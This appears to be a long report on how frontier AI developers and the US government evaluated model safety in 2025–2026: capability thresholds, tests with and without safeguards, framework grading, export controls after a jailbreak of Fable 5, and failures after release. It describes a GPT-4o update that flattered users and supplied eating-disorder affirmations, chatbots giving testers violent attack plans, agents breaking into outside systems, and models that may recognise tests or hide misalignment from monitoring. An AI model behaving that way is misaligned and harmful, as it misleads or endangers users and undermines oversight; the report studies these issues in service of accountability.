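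Astra's release was unusual only in the level of its rating. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 after deciding to treat it as High in biology and chemistry, with the safeguards that rating requires. OpenAI did the same with the three GPT-5.6 models, which it also rated High in cybersecurity. The ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

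| Model | Thresholds reached, or treated as reached | What the developer relied on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry | The safeguards tied to that rating |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Safeguards said to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and a limited preview first |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Stronger protections, and restricted access to advanced hacking skills |
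| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1, but not CB-2 | Extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology, chemistry and self-improvement | Refusal training and separate filters, among other safeguards |

The release of these models does not show that their capabilities are low. A model can also pass in two ways at once. Fable 5.1 was above CB-1 with safeguards and below CB-2, so the decision is supported by evidence about its safeguards for CB-1 and evidence about the limits of its capabilities for CB-2.

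The phrase "treated as" matters because some ratings are only precautions. OpenAI moved from a precaution to a firm finding on Astra within about a month. Anyone comparing two models with the same rating would need to know whether each rating is a precaution or a firm finding.

### The missing link between score and conclusion

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, compared the conclusions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew about biological weapons and hacking with the results they published. The companies claimed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities but did not explain how the scores supported this. They rarely said what score would have worried them, and often gave no human results for comparison.

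Stein-Perlman also argued that poor elicitation made the scores too low. In some tests, the model lacked useful tools or had only one attempt, and outside evaluators sometimes got better results. Nobody had the job of checking whether a company had interpreted its tests properly, and companies sometimes changed or dropped a standard without explanation. He thought better tests and outside accountability would take work, but that a company could easily publish its results and state what result would change its mind.

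OpenAI's reports have since moved some way towards this. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High biological capability from those used for Critical, and puts others under "additional informational assessments", so readers can now see which results were meant to inform which decision. This matters because a card includes many tests that are interesting but don't affect these decisions. Turner quotes one that OpenAI calls exploratory, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

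Sorting the tests still does not show what result would have reached the threshold. Mowshowitz made that complaint about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, more than a year after Stein-Perlman's article. The estimated time saved had risen from 8.4 working days to 15, and Anthropic judged this insufficient for CB-2. That judgment does not show whether 30 days would have been enough, or whether feasibility would first have had to rise above 3 out of 10. If the company has not decided this before testing, it can always find the latest increase too small.

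Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with the decision on CB-2, and thought that Anthropic's judgements, though informal, are right most of the time. This is a reasonable defence of discretion, since a fixed number might be wrong, and experts who have watched a team struggle with a model know things that the model's score leaves out. But Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. A record of good decisions about gradual improvements is little help with such a jump, because the most important decision would be the first of its kind.

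### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found a different gap when they reviewed what the leading developers had published about their models. Their paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, calls for results from tests both with and without safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting around them, and a test with safeguards measures how hard they are to get around.

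Capability results and safeguard results are each misleading alone. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look harmless until someone bypasses the refusals or steals the weights. If a model without safeguards shows a dangerous capability, publishing its weights is clearly unsafe, but the company may still be able to offer it through a monitored service. Weak refusals do little harm in a model that has no dangerous capabilities, but the same weakness could be dangerous in a more capable successor.

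Most developers had reported only one side:

- OpenAI gave both for o1, in some detail.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without explaining how seldom they refused, and published no results with safeguards on.
- Google reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, and wrote that it refused more often than earlier models without giving a rate. Customers could meanwhile train some versions of Gemini 1.5 further on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove.
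- Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, and did not make clear whether it had tested the model with safeguards or without.

The researchers also tried the method. They had no models without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions too mild to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to make a weapon might send. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their shorter account, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who reported only knowledge would have rated the two models about equally dangerous.

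The cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary choices for a demonstration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on knowledge, so a cut-off of 50% would have moved it from the group with limited knowledge to the group that is capable but well guarded. The contrast between o1 and GPT-4o does not depend on the exact cut-offs.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation ran in late 2026 on several versions of one model before launch. The versions meant for the public had refusal training backed up by classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous biology. Another version had the classifiers switched off, and another had no biological safeguards.

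One task tested whether the model would help someone get around the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Every public version refused every time, so a tester who saw only those would have found nothing wrong. With the classifiers off, the model refused just 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused them all. The classifiers hid a failure in the model's own refusals, which would matter whenever someone got past the classifiers or had permission to use the model without them.

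SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even with the classifiers off. That is a good result for outside testing, but it would be stronger evidence if the new version had also refused a fresh set of similar requests, since a developer can fix a model's behaviour on a known test more easily than in general.

The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the version with its classifiers off scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that result and warned that the score does not describe the help available to ordinary users. Together, these figures show a highly capable model, a strong outer safeguard and a weak inner one that OpenAI then repaired, details that the word "passed"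 alone would leave out.

### Grading the rules behind a pass

A pass also depends on the rules a developer sets for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

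Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the policies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks outside the categories they had already chosen. Many wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several judged their own risk partly by comparison with competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry.

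These scores need careful interpretation. The graders, most of them from SaferAI, marked what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They focused more on whether a commitment was present than on its quality, and they acknowledge that the marking involved judgement. The criteria come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders. Nuclear power has also had decades to develop its rules.

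Much of the shortfall isn't due to the youth of the field, because a company that combined the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54% in the study, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies work better as internal tools for improving a company's practice than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. If a policy is vague about how much risk is acceptable, a model can pass and be released in full compliance with it, and outsiders still can't tell how much risk the company has accepted.

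They also found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that without a record of changes nobody could tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does list changes to the company's policy since its previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and changes to what it redacts.

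### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same report gives a much fuller argument than a system card usually does. Anthropic makes eight claims to show that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do serious harm unnoticed. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

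METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

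METR's agreement that risk is low rests on something like Anthropic's first claim, and leaves Anthropic's claims about hidden misalignment largely unsupported. The summary "independent evaluator agrees that risk is low" would be true, but many readers would take it as an endorsement of Anthropic's evidence. As models become more capable, the first claim will become harder to defend. METR's reason for agreeing would then no longer hold, and Anthropic would need the evidence that METR found inadequate.

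METR's doubt about the methods is even more serious. By Kaur's likelihood ratio, a method that would indicate low risk regardless of the actual risk provides no evidence. METR did not claim the methods were that uninformative, but if it is unsure they would detect danger, it has to base its own view of the risk on other evidence, as it did.

Access also changed METR's conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to redact details that would help an attacker, but here the redactions made the published report look more reassuring than the full one, and only an outsider with access could have discovered this.

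### What investors were told

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, that describes its business and its risks. In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, the day after it launched Fable 5.2, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

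Anthropic appears to have reached a different conclusion in the system card for the new model, where it decided not to trigger what seems to be the same threshold. Mowshowitz objected to this decision on 11 November, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

The different purposes of the two documents only partly explain the difference between them. A system card assesses a particular model and a filing for investors looks ahead, but the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. The company also has different incentives in each case. It can face legal claims for leaving a known risk out of a filing, whereas at a launch it has reason to reassure people. Someone who wants to know what a company believes about its models should probably read both.

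### Scope, access, conflicts of interest and expiry

Several proposals would make these reports easier to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of how researchers test language models, recommends reporting a model's capability, its resistance to misuse and its developer's openness separately, because a single safety score lets strength in one hide weakness in another. It also recommends that testers fix the model version and the number of attempts in advance. Basic statistical practice needs to improve too. In a review of 445 articles about benchmarks that the paper cites, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

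Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies that cannot publish everything should at least disclose whether their models exceeded thresholds set in advance, and give government institutes the versions without safeguards so that they can check the result. At the time, outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on. A draft of the European Union's code of practice would have required AI developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

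SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an evaluator can already disclose which versions it tested and when. The team got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and finished on 13 November, four days before the public launch. Readers can tell from these dates that the testers had about a week with something close to the final product.

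The report also addresses independence. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum for transparent independent assessments, and its full technical report includes a review against that standard. This is evidence that the standard is being adopted, though it comes from one evaluator that volunteered. A reader should also want to know who paid for a test, whether the developer could delay or edit the report, and whether the evaluator hopes for more work from the same company.

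The expiry of a pass has received less attention, although models and their safeguards change quickly. OpenAI keeps a log of changes to its Astra system card. On 29 September, less than four weeks after launch, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

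That may well have been the right decision, since a safeguard that blocks ordinary biology hinders legitimate work. But a refusal rate measured in June no longer described the product customers were using in August. Customers can see from a change log that the product has changed, but to know whether the old result still holds, they would need the developer to state in advance which changes invalidate it and to repeat the test when one occurs.

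## United States government testing in 2026 and how it was described

Customers may give more weight to a government's involvement than to a company's announcement of its own test results. In the summer of 2026, the US government tested several frontier models, asked OpenAI to hold back one model family, and imposed restrictions that took two Anthropic models offline. Officials, companies and reporters described the outcomes with words such as "approved" and "vetted", although the president's order on AI testing set up no approval process.

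The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that succeeded the American institute that tested o1, handled much of the testing. In early May the government announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets drugs. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, citing Politico, reported that the White House chief of staff then had to reassure the industry. The order that followed did not create an AI equivalent of the FDA.

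### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

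Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The privacy professionals' association IAPP noted that an earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days.

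The order's tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or other risks. The order also mentions only capabilities, not safeguards, so even an excellent result on its benchmark would not show how well the released product resists misuse.

The label "covered" is therefore a warning. Suppose the developer of a fictitious model, Larch, asks whether it is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is not. The developer learns that Larch is below the government's threshold for hacking ability, but cannot tell a customer how far below because the threshold is secret.

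The order gives nobody the power to approve or block a release. Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported this correctly within days. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

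The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though several news reports described them as a review before public release. The order does not require the government to test the model again, or to announce anything, before the general public gets it.

At the end of the process, a developer may have a decision on whether its model is covered and a list of early customers. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer may not see the results. The order does not provide for a certificate, a public finding or an expiry date. It also creates no enforceable right against the government, so a customer who relied on a federal test would have no claim under the order if the model later caused harm.

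### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. As with the later 5.2 versions, the two were one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went to a small group doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

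On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export control powers of its kind. The directive's legal basis was separate from Executive Order 14409, whose framework did not yet exist.

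According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

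Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action (*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne in 2026). The government's side is harder to judge because, by Anthropic's account, the directive did not detail the security concern.

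The government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, then restricted the model three days after launch. Regardless of who was right about the risk, a customer who took the government's part in those tests as a lasting endorsement would have been mistaken.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July. If officials had been ranking the two models by how hard they were to misuse, they would presumably have released Fable 5 first. The order makes more sense if they were deciding which users to trust.

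Before the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. As with OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests, fixing a known problem is weaker evidence that the model will resist the next attack. Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

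Anthropic also promised the government more than the order asks for. It would give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, lend staff to the testers and set aside computing power for them. And it pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a system that scores a jailbreak on four things:

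- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can find it.

A standard like this would help outsiders interpret a decision to impose or lift a restriction, because they could ask what score the government had relied on. In June they could see only that access had stopped and then resumed.

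### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. At the government's request, it offered them only to a small group of customers, about 20 according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had told the government which customers were taking part, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

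CAISI then tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI made "many changes" and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive". OpenAI then launched the models publicly on 9 July.

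If Altman's account is right, the review had a real effect on the release, which not all formal certifications do. But a customer can't tell from "many changes" whether OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, altered its monitoring or did something else. OpenAI judged Sol to be below its Critical threshold for hacking and released it with the safeguards its High rating requires. The government's review ended without an objection to a wider launch.

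Accounts at the time differed on whether this amounted to permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order and described it correctly.

OpenAI also faced pressure beyond the order. The technology site Techopedia wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. When OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, a directive from Lutnick's department had already kept a rival's best models offline for two weeks. A company in that position would be reckless to treat a request as optional. Reporters who wrote of "permission" described this pressure fairly, even though no law that the White House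 acknowledged required OpenAI to ask.

### What "approved" and "vetted" referred to

Readers can mistake permission to sell a model for a finding that the model is safe. Some of the wording made this mistake needlessly easy.

Much of the description was about customers. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. The Associated Press described these partners as customers "approved by the Trump administration", and Quartz called them "government-vetted partners". "Vetted" here describes the partners. A business on such a list has learned that officials trust it with the model, which is close to the opposite of learning that the model is harmless.

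When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick posted that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" was accurate, since the government was lifting a legal restriction, but "analyze and approve" also sounds like the result of a safety examination. "Alignment" strengthens that impression because it is also a technical term in AI safety, though Lutnick probably meant agreement among agencies or with American interests.

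Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* went further than Axios by reporting that OpenAI "had to submit the three models to government for approval". In August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) applied the word "safety" to a framework for testing hacking ability. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) has a headline of about the same length but makes clear that the tests cover hacking and are voluntary, so limited space does little to justify SiliconANGLE's wording.

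| Words | Who used them | What they described | Could a reader take them as a judgement of the model's safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approved a limited release" | AsiaOne, from the Associated Press | Access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations | Unlikely, because "limited" suggests caution |
| "government-vetted partners" | Quartz | The first customers for GPT-5.6 | Only by transferring "vetted" from the customers to the model |
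| "approved a broad release" | Quartz | The end of the limits on GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| "green light" | Axios; the White House rejected the term | The same decision | Yes, though it suggests timing more than quality |
| "analyze and approve Fable 5" | Lutnick | The end of export controls | Yes |
| "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, reporting the view of CAISI's researchers | Fable 5's safeguards, old and new | Yes, and it is a judgement, but only of the safeguards |

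Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its earlier and its new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", which comes closest to an official verdict on safety. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the government restricted Fable 5. This favourable opinion covers one layer of protection, and readers learned of it from Anthropic itself.

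Techopedia then went further than Anthropic's post, reporting that CAISI had "verified" that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. In the post, Anthropic gives that figure as its own and attributes only the general opinion to CAISI. CAISI may also have checked the figure, but the post does not show that it did.

### A finished framework that nobody published

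The tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 took place before the order's framework was ready, so neither model could have passed a review under it. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework.

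The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the details would go only to a select group of companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. They have a commercial reason to object, since a company that knows what the government will test can prepare and tell its customers what to expect.

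The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. By then Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as almost entirely redacted. Marcus learned little from them except the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes, and said the group would continue the case.

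In June the Wall Street Journal also reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI, the testing centre, to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connected this to a dispute inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

### Reasons for secrecy, and the objections

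There are good security reasons to keep parts of a hacking benchmark secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack. Developers who knew the tasks could also manipulate the results, which is the reason the UK institute gives for its own confidentiality. The order refers only generally to national security considerations and does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified.

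In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and developers build on its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He also accepted much of the security case, praising the NSA's expertise and warning that adversaries might steal American technology, feed models malicious instructions or poison their training data.

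Budd's compromise seems workable. The government could keep the tasks secret, where the case for secrecy is strongest, and still publish which model and safeguards it tested, for which threats, and whether the result was above or below the threshold. Most of the confusion over the summer's releases came from the missing scope and results. A customer could benefit from knowing that a test covered only hacking, even without seeing the exploit code.

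The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The order also sets no public criteria for trusted partners, who get the most capable models first. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had similarly objected in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access.

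Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation, proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. Liu would also have the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, choose the assessors, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. The arrangement would still be a clear improvement as a check on technical errors, though Liu accepts that it would take time and money.

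Over the autumn, testing also moved closer to the president's staff. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders report to him and his chief of staff. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that he had also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

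On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls CAISSI the "U.S. center for AI safety", although neither its old name nor its new one includes the word "safety". Reporting to the White House does not mean that anyone changed a test result. But if a president's staff want a launch to go ahead or a company to be punished, outsiders cannot tell from unpublished results whether a finding is technical or political.

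### Do customers rely on government testing?

This matters more if buyers treat a federal test as a reason to trust a model. The consultancy SEN-X (2026) encouraged something like this in a 6 May newsletter, advising businesses that sell AI products to regulated customers to ask their suppliers "which of their models have been CAISI-reviewed". It also predicted that government testing would become a requirement for federal and defence contracts, and possibly in healthcare and finance.

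A buyer can reasonably start by asking whether the government tested a model, but a bare "yes" is nearly useless. For Fable 5's safeguards, the answer would have been "yes" on 9 June, on 12 June, when the government restricted the model, and on 1 July, when it returned. A buyer would also have to ask which version CAISI tested, what it tested for, and what it found. If CAISI publishes nothing, the buyer has to rely on the seller for those answers.

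Budd's letter describes a sounder use of government tests. He noted that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid those models. A published flaw gives businesses a good reason to avoid a product, at least until someone fixes it, but they have little reason to buy a product just because no flaws have been published. They had even less reason after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

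SEN-X's advice is one newsletter's opinion and does not show that any customer, procurement office or insurer has mistaken a government test for a safety certificate. That mistake is plausible but not documented. It could arise from the order's plans for defence. Section 2 tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital that receives a model this way has official encouragement to use it to find holes in its network, and its managers could easily conclude that the government had also found the model fit to use with patients.

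## What happened after release to models that had passed

Whether such a conclusion would hurt anyone depends on how models behave once people use them. A few cases are documented well enough to compare. For each, the table lists what the developer checked, what it decided, what happened, and whether the checks covered what went wrong. The last two rows are included for contrast, since neither is a failure after a pass.

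| Case | What the developer checked | Decision | What happened | Did the checks cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Usefulness, misuse, some health questions, a small user trial | Release | The model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | No |
| Four public chatbots, spring 2026 | Varied by company, but all four had safeguards against such requests | Already public | Government testers obtained attack plans | The safeguards did; the usual capability thresholds did not |
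| Agent intrusions, 2026 | The tests were still running | None yet | Models broke into outside systems | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within its instructions, reporting its actions honestly | No release | The public never got the model | Yes |

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

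OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday, describes the company's usual checks before an update:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model, known inside the company as "vibe checks".
- Safety tests that can block a launch. Most concerned direct harm by a malicious user, though some covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
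- An A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions.

OpenAI did not say whether it also ran dangerous capability evaluations on this update, and such evaluations would not have measured flattery anyway. The case is therefore more about release checks in general, but OpenAI made the same kind of inference when it took good results on what it measured as sufficient reason to launch.

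The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to score higher. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

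The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to optimize. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model should score at least as well on that measure as a balanced one. By Kaur's likelihood ratio, a good score was no evidence against sycophancy and may have been weak evidence for it.

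The only warning came from the hands-on sessions, where some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process tested for neither. Managers released the model because its numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

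OpenAI's decision to launch is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. Testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out fine, and a company that halted every launch for that reason would release very little. The more avoidable mistake was having no test for a known risk. OpenAI promised to add one, to let behaviour problems block a launch even without exact measurements, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

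### People who ask a chatbot for personal advice

The safety tests in 2025 mostly covered users who want to hurt somebody else. In ordinary conversation, the person at risk is often the user, who isn't trying to get around any safeguards. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example, credited to Bloomberg, from when the update was live. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

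That user was pretending, so the exchange does not show actual harm, but someone who was really ill could presumably have received the same reply. OpenAI acknowledged that the update raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The company's own document therefore establishes that a released model treated vulnerable people badly, but it does not report that anyone came to harm or estimate how many conversations went wrong.

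Whether the tests covered this is less clear than it was for flattery, because OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health. But a model can answer a single question about self-harm well and still do harm by agreeing a little more with each message. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test made of separate questions would also fail to account for those changes.

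OpenAI wrote that people were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A pass can go out of date without any change to the model if people start using it for something the testers hadn't considered.

OpenAI has since widened its tests. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users and several tests of whether the model deceives the people it works for. A buyer in 2026 can at least look up whether the developer ran such tests, which a ChatGPT user in April 2025 could not. OpenAI had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little information about them.

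### The government's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tested the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies that make them. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four gave the testers detailed information that could help someone plan and carry out a violent attack. Two of the plans involved explosives and two targeted the electrical grid.

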